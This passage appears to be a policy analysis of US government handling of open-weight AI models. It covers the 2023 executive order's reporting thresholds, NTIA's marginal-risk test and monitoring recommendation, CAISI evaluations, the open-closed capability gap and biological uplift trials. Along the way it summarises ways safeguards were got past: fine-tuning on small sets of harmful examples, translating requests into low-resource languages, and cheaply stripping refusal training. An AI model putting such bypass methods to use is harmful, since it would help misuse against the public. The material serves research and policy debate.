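The definition depends on how dangerous a model is, which is hard to measure. Commerce was supposed to set technical conditions determining who had to report. Until it did, the reporting requirements applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, such as DNA.

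The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. Tim Fist of CNAS cited researchers who reversed an AI system for finding medicines so that it found toxic chemicals. The threshold doesn't fit the definition very well, because a model trained mainly on biological sequences would probably fail the conditions of broad data and wide applicability, and might also be too small.

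Administration officials said they had set the threshold at 10^26 operations to cover future models but not existing ones. Leaked information suggested that OpenAI had used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, a fifth of the threshold. The computation used for large models was doubling roughly every ten months, a rate at which it would grow fivefold in about two years. The EU later set its own threshold at 10^25, which GPT-4 would have exceeded by the same estimate.

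According to Narayanan and colleagues, all the open-weight models of the time were well below the 10^26 reporting threshold. They doubted that any criterion fixed in advance could predict how risky a particular model would be, but thought the reports might give the government a better overall picture. They also expected some developers to stay just under the threshold if reporting became a burden.

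Narayanan and colleagues also pointed out that people who fine-tuned a published model would not need to register the result, which was a more serious gap for open weights. The drafters had recognised this danger in the words "easily modified". But the threshold made those words irrelevant to most models, because a model trained with 10^25 operations triggered no report however easily someone could make it dangerous.

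Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report them too. Fist equated this threshold to around 50,000 of the best AI chips of 2023. Running at 30% of capacity, a cluster of that size performs 10^26 operations in about 40 days.

The order mostly did not cover foreign developers. It directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Until Commerce set other criteria, this covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster above the size threshold. Fist pointed out that a foreign customer could avoid the report by using a smaller cluster for longer. A Chinese company training on its own chips in China did not have to report anything, even if it planned to publish the weights for Americans to download.

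### Section 4.6 orders a consultation

Only section 4.6 deals directly with publishing weights. It says that widely available weights can bring "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks", such as the removal of safeguards. It gives the Secretary of Commerce 270 days, until late July 2024, to consult the public and report to the president with recommendations. The secretary had to act through the head of NTIA and consult the Secretary of State.

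The order called for consultation on the risk that people would fine-tune models or remove their safeguards, and on the benefit to innovation and research, including AI safety research. The consultation would also cover voluntary, regulatory or international measures that might manage the risks while preserving the benefits. The order gave weights posted publicly on the internet as an example of "widely available" but did not define the term precisely, leaving NTIA to consider cases such as weights shared with a large group of approved researchers.

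Some observers had expected a restriction. In July Fist had cited a New York Times report that the coming order would focus on export controls, and said these might cover frontier models themselves. After the order came out, Scharre argued for using such controls to stop companies from publishing the most advanced models, because Chinese laboratories with access to published weights would not need the advanced chips that the US was trying to deny them. He conceded that publication also helps start-ups and academics, who can't spend tens of millions of dollars on training. His colleague Caleb Withers complained that developers of downloadable models had not seriously discussed when a model's dangers would outweigh those benefits, and hoped the consultation would produce some agreement.

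A consultation was a reasonable choice in October 2023, when no open-weight model came near the reporting threshold and researchers disagreed about the evidence, but it left the government without a stated position on publishing weights for at least nine months. The order contained no exemption for open or non-commercial models, so a university and a large company would have had the same duties above the threshold.

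### The proposed rule and the revocation

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, began with a one-off mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. Three days later, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that the administration had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from developers of the most powerful systems.

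That September, the bureau proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal. Every quarter, companies would notify the bureau of any training run above 10^26 operations planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them in confidence. A separate survey would cover models trained mainly on biological data.

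The bureau justified these requirements as industrial policy for defence. It argued that manufacturers of military equipment would need reliable and secure AI models, so officials had to know who was building such models and how well they worked. It also wanted to prepare for adversaries using the models, and to judge whether safeguards against theft and misuse were adequate. It could ask about any matter relevant to safety or national security, which was broad enough to include a plan to publish weights. But a company would not have had to wait for the bureau's decision before publishing them.

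The proposal counted fine-tuning as training, but the reporting duty applied to a single training run above 10^26 operations, so the usual modification of a downloaded model, which takes less computation, was exempt. "Company" included universities and any other organised group, so the duty could have covered volunteers training an open model together. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that the model threshold was still above "all or virtually all models in use".

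Commerce had not finalised the rule when the administration changed. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, as he confirmed to Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). Three days later he signed the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, an order that required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's. The 10^26 figure remained briefly in the Biden administration's export rule, issued earlier that month. By then NTIA had already delivered the report that section 4.6 required.

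## NTIA's consultation and its test of marginal risk

NTIA published its request for comment in the Federal Register (2024) on February 26, 2024, 119 days into the 270 that Biden's order allowed. Comments were due by March 27. NTIA asked nine questions, most with several parts, ranging from what "widely available" means to whether hosting sites such as Hugging Face should accept models that fall short of safety standards.

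NTIA asked how the risks of publishing weights compare with the risks of keeping them private and, for security threats, with the risks of other software and information sources. Kapoor and colleagues' paper on marginal risk came out a day after NTIA's request, which cited an earlier policy brief by several of the same authors.

NTIA counted 332 responses, but the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives the total as 362. Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, complained about the short deadline.

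### What the commenters wanted

NTIA reported that commenters "generally agreed" on judging open weights by the risks and benefits they add. It quotes 17 supporting comments in its endnotes but doesn't say how many commenters disagreed. Some of the 17 came from groups with very different concerns. Microsoft wanted risk assessments to compare open weights with existing systems, and Mozilla wanted marginal risk at the centre of debates about safety. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, concerned about biological weapons, also accepted the comparison with existing technology.

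Databricks, a data and AI software company, took the most permissive position of the commenters discussed here. It argued that the benefits of open models substantially outweigh the marginal risks, and that developers should be free to publish weights "even at the frontier level".

Meta (2024) was more cautious, writing that not every model should be open. It had published only a demonstration and a paper for Audiobox, an audio generator that people could use to impersonate someone's voice, and had kept back a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. It thought developers of very advanced models might reasonably give researchers access first. Meta also admitted that a developer can't patch an open model the way it patches ordinary software. But it argued that open release reduces risk overall, because many outsiders look for flaws, whereas a criminal who finds a flaw in a closed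 model is unlikely to report it. That comparison is a bit unfair, since criminals have no reason to report flaws in open models either. The most severe risk on Meta's list was that the US would restrict open models while other countries supported them.

OpenAI (2024) accepted that there are many paths to safe AI. Its strongest evidence for closed models, which NTIA quotes, was that OpenAI and Microsoft had detected state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and had disrupted their operations. The companies couldn't have done this if the weights had been public. NTIA replied that the hackers had used closed models, so adversaries may use them even when open ones are available.

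In its *Response to Request for Comment* (2024), Google described itself as one of a handful of companies that had released both leading closed models (Gemini) and open-weight ones (the smaller Gemma models). It rejected a binary choice between open and closed.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) disputed that robust safeguards separate closed models from open ones. Researchers had largely undone the safeguards of Llama 2, and of GPT-3.5 Turbo through its API, by fine-tuning each on fewer than 100 harmful examples. Another team got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time by translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu. The fake sexual images of Taylor Swift and the robocalls imitating President Biden in early 2024 both came from closed tools.

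The center acknowledged that the same examples also illustrate the advantage of closed models. Microsoft adjusted its filters after the Swift images, and ElevenLabs, the company whose tool produced the robocalls, blocked the user. The center still concluded that nobody had made an adequate case that existing or imminent open models pose a substantial marginal risk.

The most concrete warning came from Johns Hopkins, in a passage that NTIA quoted about Evo, an open-weight model that works with DNA. Less than a month after Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans. These viruses aren't known to cause disease, and gene therapies use them, so the fine-tuning may well have been harmless. But it showed how little control Evo's developers had over what others trained the model on after its release.

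RAND, a research institute that often advises the US government, recommended that officials weighing any restriction consider which foreign developers could build an equally capable model. It also said that working with other countries would be critical.

Several commenters also estimated how far open models lagged behind closed ones. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put the gap at about 1.5 years, based on benchmark scores. The company Unlearn.AI put it at six months to a year. Meta said nobody could give a general estimate, but it seems to have been addressing how quickly developers can build products on a model instead. Hugging Face (2024) observed that a comparable open model had followed every recent prominent closed one.

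### The three conditions

NTIA turned the idea of marginal risk into a test with three conditions. A risk of publishing weights counts only if it is greater than:

1. the risk from dual-use foundation models whose weights are private;
2. the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models that fall outside the executive order's definition, for example because they are too small;
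3. the risk from weights that developers have already published.

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that writes convincing phishing emails. Publishing the weights adds no marginal risk if criminals can get such emails just as easily from a closed model, a small model on a laptop, or last year's open models. The risk counts only if the new model would give criminals something that none of these alternatives gives them. The same test applies to benefits, so a new open model's help to researchers counts only if existing models don't already provide it.

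The first condition prevents the government from restricting open models more tightly than closed ones with a similar balance of risks and benefits. The second excludes problems that a rule about large models wouldn't solve. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) had recommended much the same two comparisons, which also appear in Kapoor and colleagues' definition of marginal risk.

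The third condition makes clear that existing technology includes earlier open models, which this definition left vague. NTIA included them because nobody can recall published weights, so a restriction works best on models that are still unpublished. This is sensible, but it also creates the biggest problem with the test.

### What the test found on weapons and cyberattacks

On public safety, NTIA considered cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The executive order had also named the danger of AI systems evading human control, but NTIA left this out because it thought the AI agents of 2024 were too limited for a meaningful discussion.

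Open weights could help someone who wants to make a weapon but cannot jailbreak a closed model. Researchers had removed the safety features of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. But NTIA stated that no current model, open or closed, offered "uplift" in making such weapons, meaning an advantage over what people could already find on the internet. Anyone making such a weapon would also need materials, laboratory equipment and practical skill. NTIA warned that future models might offer uplift, especially if they reasoned better over many steps or if developers trained them on confidential data.

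NTIA's statement about uplift was firmer than its evidence. NTIA cited no study in support, and its endnote mentions only a possible counterexample, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. On the same page, NTIA wrote that it "remains unclear" how the information from open models compares with what people can get from closed models and search engines. It also warned that existing tests might not cover every open model. NTIA could more safely have said that nobody had yet shown a clear advantage.

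NTIA also called the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear. It thought the most significant near-term increase in risk might come from phishing and similar tricks. Llama 2 may already have helped attackers steal employees' login details. But free hacking tools such as Metasploit were already online, and hackers might not think it worth the effort to switch to open models. Open models also help defenders and outside researchers who audit models. NTIA did not decide whether attackers or defenders gain more.

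### Geopolitics, society and competition

NTIA accepted that American open weights can help rivals but also spread American influence. Many American open models were better than most closed models from other countries. CNAS had told NTIA that leading Chinese laboratories were using the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to build models of similar quality. Rival armed forces might also adapt open models for tasks such as recognising targets. NTIA considered the marginal effect on foreign military research unknown.

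NTIA's clearest finding was that open models increase the marginal risk of child sexual abuse material and of fake sexual images of real people, compared with both closed models and older technology. Making realistic fakes once took skill and a lot of time. With open models, people can produce enough of them to overwhelm moderators and the police, whereas the provider of a closed model can block the prompts.

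NTIA's findings on other social harms were weaker. It wrote that open models had introduced some marginal risk to elections through deepfakes, but that current ones might not worsen the problem much because closed tools can also produce deepfakes. It found mixed assessments of disinformation risk and called for more research on discrimination.

Strictly speaking, the finding on sexual images fails NTIA's own test, because a harm that small models already cause isn't a marginal risk of large ones. NTIA set the minimum for a dual-use foundation model at ten billion parameters. Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the models responsible for the harm, has 860 million, and no open-weight text-to-image model had reached ten billion at the time. NTIA acknowledged that it was extrapolating from models outside its definition. It was right to extrapolate, because it would otherwise have left out the best-documented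 harm.

The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted to compare large models with small ones because controlling the spread of small models would be much harder, if not impossible. That is a good argument against restricting large models to prevent fake images, but it doesn't make the images any less harmful. The size limit was also going out of date. By July 2024, Llama 3 8B was beating Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, although only the older model had enough parameters to meet the definition. As small models improve, more of large models' capabilities stop counting as marginal risks.

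NTIA thought that open weights would do little to reduce the dominance of the companies building the most advanced models. Meta alone expected to spend more than $7 billion on AI chips in 2024, while the US government's planned research computing programme had requested $2.6 billion over six years. Open weights were more likely to help firms that build products on models, because a start-up doesn't have to train its own model or pay for someone else's. NTIA worried most that many open models might give a false impression of competition while a few companies still controlled the chips and skilled staff.

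Overall, NTIA concluded that models were changing too fast for anyone to say whether the marginal risks exceeded the marginal benefits. Public Knowledge, a US advocacy group, welcomed this as confirmation that many arguments for restriction lacked concrete evidence. That reading is fair but partial, because NTIA had found the evidence inconclusive both for and against restriction.

### Evidence that may come too late

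The test doesn't handle unknown risks well. Nobody can show that an unmeasured risk is greater than the risk from the alternatives, so in practice it is not counted. This is a reasonable rule for harms that a government can reverse, but a government can't recall weights once they are published.

Researchers mostly study already-released models, which provides a baseline but reveals little about the next model. NTIA conceded that the evidence for a restriction "might arise only after" the release of the models in question, "closed or open".

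The words "closed or open" make the concession less damaging. If a dangerous ability shows up in a closed model first, the government has time to decide what to do before an open model catches up, a gap that estimates from Unlearn.AI and the Center for AI Policy put at between six months and 1.5 years. But this works only if somebody tests what the closed model could do without its safeguards and officials act on the results in time. There may also be no earlier closed model to test, particularly for specialised tools such as Evo.

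### The rising baseline

Comparing a new model with weights that are already public works well for a single decision, because blocking a model that is no more dangerous than the ones people already have protects nobody. The comparison causes problems when a government uses it repeatedly, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

As an invented example, suppose officials could score risk in points and would restrict any release whose marginal risk exceeded 10. Suppose also that five successive open models each add 4 points.

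| Release | Increase over the previous release | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 |

If officials measure each model against the previous release, no model comes close to the limit, yet together the models add 20 points, twice the limit for a single model. If officials measure from the start instead, the third release crosses the limit, and blocking it and all later models would keep the total at 8.

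The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out this cumulative problem, which a fixed starting point would reveal. Measuring added risk from a fixed point is still marginal-risk reasoning, so the criticism applies to the choice of baseline and not to the idea of counting only added risk. NTIA could have fixed a date for the comparison with existing weights, but it didn't.

A fixed baseline also has problems. Benefits can accumulate as risks do, so officials would have to count the total benefit of all five models too. The risks may not simply add up, because defenders can adapt between releases. As RAND's comment implies, blocking the third release achieves little if a foreign developer publishes an equivalent model a month later. These problems don't justify a baseline that only ever moves up, but they mean a large total risk isn't automatically a reason to restrict the next model.

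NTIA anticipated part of the objection. It wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another unsafe open model, and that the government should manage the risks of open and closed models alike. This is the right principle, but the three conditions do not put it into effect. A model as dangerous as its predecessors has a marginal risk of zero, so officials have no reason under the test to stop its release. They would need a separate limit on how dangerous any model may be, regardless of what else is available, and NTIA did not propose one.

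## NTIA's recommendation: monitor now, restrict only past a threshold

NTIA had to advise the president on open weights, though it had found too little evidence to say whether their added risks exceeded their added benefits. In July 2024 it recommended that the government leave open weights unrestricted for now, monitor specific risks, and restrict future models only if those risks passed a threshold.

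### Restrict, monitor or promote

NTIA weighed three policies. The first was to restrict the weights of certain classes of dual-use foundation models. The government could ban their publication, control exports, license the firms that receive them, or require staged release. NTIA thought this could make models trained on biological data harder to misuse and could stop rival countries from building on American work. But restrictions would slow safety research and might drive investment and talent to countries with looser rules. They would achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software.

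At the other extreme, the government could leave developers alone, or use subsidies and its own purchasing to encourage them to publish model weights. This would burden developers least and help academics, whom companies have overtaken in AI research. NTIA objected that the government would learn less about the risks and might make them worse.

NTIA chose the middle option, which was to monitor the risks and build the capacity to respond. It acknowledged that this would cost the government a lot, burden smaller companies, and perhaps expose trade secrets. If done badly, monitoring could use up public money without reducing risk much. But it would give the government time to hire experts. It would also keep open models available for researchers to study, whereas a ban would have cut off some of the evidence officials needed to decide whether to impose one.

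If the government waits, it can still restrict future models, but it loses that option for every model whose weights developers publish in the meantime.

### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA proposed a three-step cycle. In the first step, the government collects evidence. For each risk, including unlikely ones, officials choose one or more indicators, a threshold for each, and a set of possible responses.

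NTIA particularly emphasized leading indicators, which are signs of what open models will later be able to do. The most obvious one is what the best closed models can do now. Much of NTIA's plan for open weights therefore depended on testing closed models. It wanted the government to encourage audits of closed models that were ahead of the open ones, and to require those audits where it had the authority. NTIA also wanted criteria for deciding which models need testing before their developers publish the weights.

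In the second step, officials compare the indicators with the thresholds and estimate the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability appearing in a leading closed model and in an open-weight one. If a closed model becomes the first to break into web browsers without human help in January, and an open model matches it in July, the runway is six months. In that time, testers have to notice the capability, and officials have to decide on a restriction and bring it into force. NTIA warned that after the open model's release, it may be impossible to remove the capability from circulation.

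The third step is to act, but only if the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. Acting need not mean restricting weights. NTIA expected that downstream measures, such as better email filters or controls on dangerous materials, would often be the most effective. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument.

NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks. It mentioned export control law and new legislation as possible legal bases for restrictions, but left the issue largely unexamined. Officials who found that a model had crossed a threshold might still have had to work out whether they could legally restrict it.

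### Two roles for structured access

NTIA treated structured access mainly as a restriction to hold in reserve. It suggested that if a model crossed a threshold, officials could decide "what capabilities should be made available, in what form, and to whom", a phrase from Shevlane's 2022 paper. Shevlane had mostly discussed developers making these choices about their own systems, while NTIA imagined the government making them. The strictest version would keep a model from the public altogether, including through an API. A milder one would let people use a hosted model but not download it. The government could also require sites such as Hugging Face not to host restricted weights. NTIA thought these measures would heavily burden open developers and should require significant evidence.

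NTIA also proposed structured access as a way to open models up. It suggested that the government could support researchers' access to models that might be risky but were too poorly understood to judge. For the same reason, it wanted independent researchers to have access to some closed models. This was probably the plan's best answer to the problem that evidence tends to arrive after release, because vetted researchers could study a model while the developer could still decide not to publish it.

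### The decision table

An appendix illustrates the cycle with one risk: that AI models let more people make a weapon. It uses two indicators, the training a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help and how easily that person can get the materials. Each combination has its own list of possible responses:

| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
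|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
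| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

"Models" means restricting both open weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of model. "Materials" means restricting physical materials. "Fine-tuning" means controlling which kinds of data customers can use to fine-tune closed models through an API.

Suppose tests show that someone with a specialised master's degree could make a weapon with a model's help, using materials from suppliers that only have to track purchases. Officials would consider restricting the models or the materials. If they then required buyers and sellers of the materials to have licences, the case would move down one row in the table, where no further action is listed. But if a better model let a hobbyist make the weapon while regulation stayed light, the case would move one column to the left, and officials could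 also consider controls on fine-tuning.

NTIA stressed that the table only illustrates how a decision might work and does not propose actual thresholds or responses. The table is still closer to a fixed limit on danger than NTIA's three conditions for marginal risk, because its grades depend on who could make a weapon and not just on how much the newest model adds. Wherever it restricts open weights, it also restricts closed models.

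The table's controls on fine-tuning closed models would not stop someone who could fine-tune an equally capable open one. The table also leaves out how soon an open model is expected, so officials would respond in the same way whether it was two years away or already public.

### What the government carried out

NTIA expected much of the testing to come from the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up within NIST. In the same month as NTIA's report, the institute released voluntary draft guidance for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). The institute asked developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, protect the weights from theft, test the model before release, and respond to misuse afterwards. Responding to misuse is difficult for developers who have published the weights. A second draft, in January 2025, covered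 marginal risk and open developers in more detail. Both drafts left developers to decide how much risk was acceptable, so they did not supply the government thresholds that NTIA wanted.

In June 2025, after the change of administration, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI has since evaluated Chinese open-weight models, starting with DeepSeek's in September 2025.

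CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* on July 8, 2026, about three weeks after Z.ai released the weights. CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on cloud servers it controlled, so it did not need Z.ai's help. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Overall, the model was similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

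CAISI also tested the safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a known software flaw. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. These results are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because CAISI used only prompts and did not test a version with the refusal training removed.

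The same assessment contains an example of a leading indicator. In CAISI's tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a closed model with limited release, scored 57.2 on ExploitBench with its external filters switched off, compared with 21.4 for GLM-5.2. In August, Z.ai reported a score of 54.4 for GLM-5.3. CAISI ran its own version of the test, so its scores are not strictly comparable with Z.ai's, but the closed model's score gave a good idea of what an open model would achieve within months.

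NIST published another evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on July 23, before the model's weights were public. The Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to release them at the end of the month. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the model scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. NTIA had hoped for this timing, although the US government had no obvious way to stop a Chinese company from publishing the weights if the evaluation had found the model more dangerous.

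CAISI now does much of the first step and some of the second. But its assessment of GLM-5.2 does not specify a score at which the government should respond, and no agency appears to have published thresholds of the kind NTIA described.

### Measuring the runway

In 2024, commenters had put the runway at between six months and a year and a half. Most later estimates are shorter.

The most recent estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses an index of general capabilities from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. Moonshot had published Kimi's weights 29 days before December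 3, and under NTIA's definition the runway ended on the day of publication, so it was 64 days.

The research group Epoch AI uses its own index of general capabilities, and its *Open-weight models* lists an average lag behind closed models of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. For cyber capabilities alone, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

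*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open-weight and closed models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and on the 32-step attack it matched ones released almost seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

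| Source and date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Commenters to NTIA, early 2024 | General capabilities | 6 to 18 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capabilities, average | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capabilities, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General capabilities of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber capabilities of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
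| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber capabilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was less far behind in hacking than in general capability, so open models are not always further behind in hacking. The figures depend heavily on the choice of tests and models, and the general and cyber figures from late 2026 are for different models. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the model's weights, so the best open model overall need not be the best at hacking. A developer can apparently delay the arrival of one dangerous capability in open models while speeding up the arrival of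 others.

Public tests also tend to make open models look better. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by roughly four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, and some public tests are now too easy to separate the best models. CAISI's results show the same pattern. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% to Mythos Preview's 99.5% on a public mathematics test, but 41.7% to 80.1% on a private test of translating software into other programming languages.

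Even two indexes from the same company can disagree. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that when the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro launched on Moonshot's API in October, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index for new releases, ahead of the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 at 53. Raschka's comparison instead places Claude Fable 5.1 two months ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The figures also depend on which closed models are counted. Raschka includes only publicly available ones and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If the government can test unreleased models, it has more lead time than these figures suggest.

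These differences make it hard to say how much the runway has shrunk since 2024. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, the month of NTIA's report. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. The runway for general capabilities may therefore have already been short in 2024, and the commenters' longer estimates may have been out of date before NTIA published its advice.

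### Waiting with a short runway

NTIA's plan requires the government to test a closed model, judge the risk, find legal authority and impose a restriction before an open model catches up. Testing can be quick (CAISI took three weeks with GLM-5.2), but the other steps are usually slow. Biden's order allowed 270 days just for NTIA's consultation, longer than any of the 2026 gaps in the table. The Commerce Department proposed its reporting rule in September 2024 and had not finished it more than four months later.

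A restriction would also have to apply to the developers releasing the most capable open weights. According to Raschka, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind the closed models when it was released on December 1, 2026. That would give officials almost six months to decide about American weights. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was already public and had a higher score, so withholding Ergo would not have kept its general level of capability from anyone. Chinese developers now determine how long officials have before capabilities like those of closed models are openly available, and American restrictions on publication do not apply to them. NTIA had recognised that the effectiveness of restrictions would depend on other countries adopting similar ones.

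Controlling access to AI's hacking abilities can still be worthwhile, because even a few months can be useful to defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before open models caught up. Anthropic sells closed models and ran the programme, but AISI likewise describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. Some observers therefore went too far in concluding that controlling access had become pointless. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that it was no longer possible to keep these abilities away from malicious users.

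Unlike this kind of preparation, a restriction requires someone to stop an open release. With two to seven months of lead time, a restriction would probably work only if officials had settled the threshold, the response and the legal authority before the closed model appeared. NTIA recommended setting thresholds and choosing responses in advance, but left the legal authority for later.

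## What studies have found about the risk of open weights

NTIA wanted the government to act on evidence about what a model lets people do that they couldn't do without it. Researchers usually measure this uplift with a trial in which some volunteers use AI and others use only the internet. Many of these trials concern biological weapons, because a mistake there could kill the most people. Most of the trials have tested closed models.

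### Two trials from early 2024

Two trials came out in January 2024, six months before NTIA's report, and many readers took them to show that AI added little to the biological risk.

The first study, RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), compared 12 teams of three researchers, who played groups planning an attack, such as a doomsday cult. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models from summer 2023. Experts scored the biology and the logistics of each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), and RAND combined the two scores.

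The plans made with AI averaged 3.30 and those made without it averaged 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

With so few teams, the study could detect only differences of about one point or more. AI could therefore have made the plans a quarter better without the researchers noticing. They estimated needing ten times as many teams to confirm a difference as small as 0.22 points. Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had AI. RAND added three teams with different backgrounds, all with AI. The one skilled at jailbreaking produced the best plan of all 15, but mainly by reading published research. The two with little experience of biology or AI came last and third from last.

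A more basic limitation of the trial as evidence about open weights is that RAND tested models with their safeguards on, and did not examine fine-tuned models or models without safeguards. One of the models refused so many questions that its users went back to searching the web. People can cheaply remove the safeguards from released weights, so someone planning an attack with an open-weight model would not face the same obstacle.

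The second trial, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), had 100 participants: 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Participants had five hours to complete five written tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat.

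GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and by 0.25 for the students. Neither increase was statistically significant, and OpenAI acknowledged that the trial could detect only very large effects. The experts used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. They may have gained more because removing refusals makes a model more helpful to an attacker, or just because experts know better what to ask.

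OpenAI's summary, "at most a mild uplift", fairly describes the average scores in its trial, but the trial could not rule out a larger effect. RAND concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of 2023, but a comparison of 12 plans is too small to support that conclusion. Elsewhere in the report, RAND wrote more carefully that its results "could not disprove the existence of risk".

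Both trials give some support to the marginal-risk argument, because they suggest that attackers can already find a lot of useful information on the internet. OpenAI found that participants could locate detailed papers on dangerous pathogens more easily than it had expected. But the trials have little bearing on the argument from irreversibility, which was mainly about more capable future models.

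### Trials with newer models

By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. Three trials published in 2026 tested whether such models make non-experts more capable.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Four of the tests had comparable scores for experts, and on three of these the novices with AI beat experts who worked without it.

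In a study by Zhang and colleagues, the models often did better alone than with a novice, so the participants were not getting the most out of them. Almost 90% of the participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. This counts against the case for closed models, because the study used hosted models whose developers could have blocked the requests.

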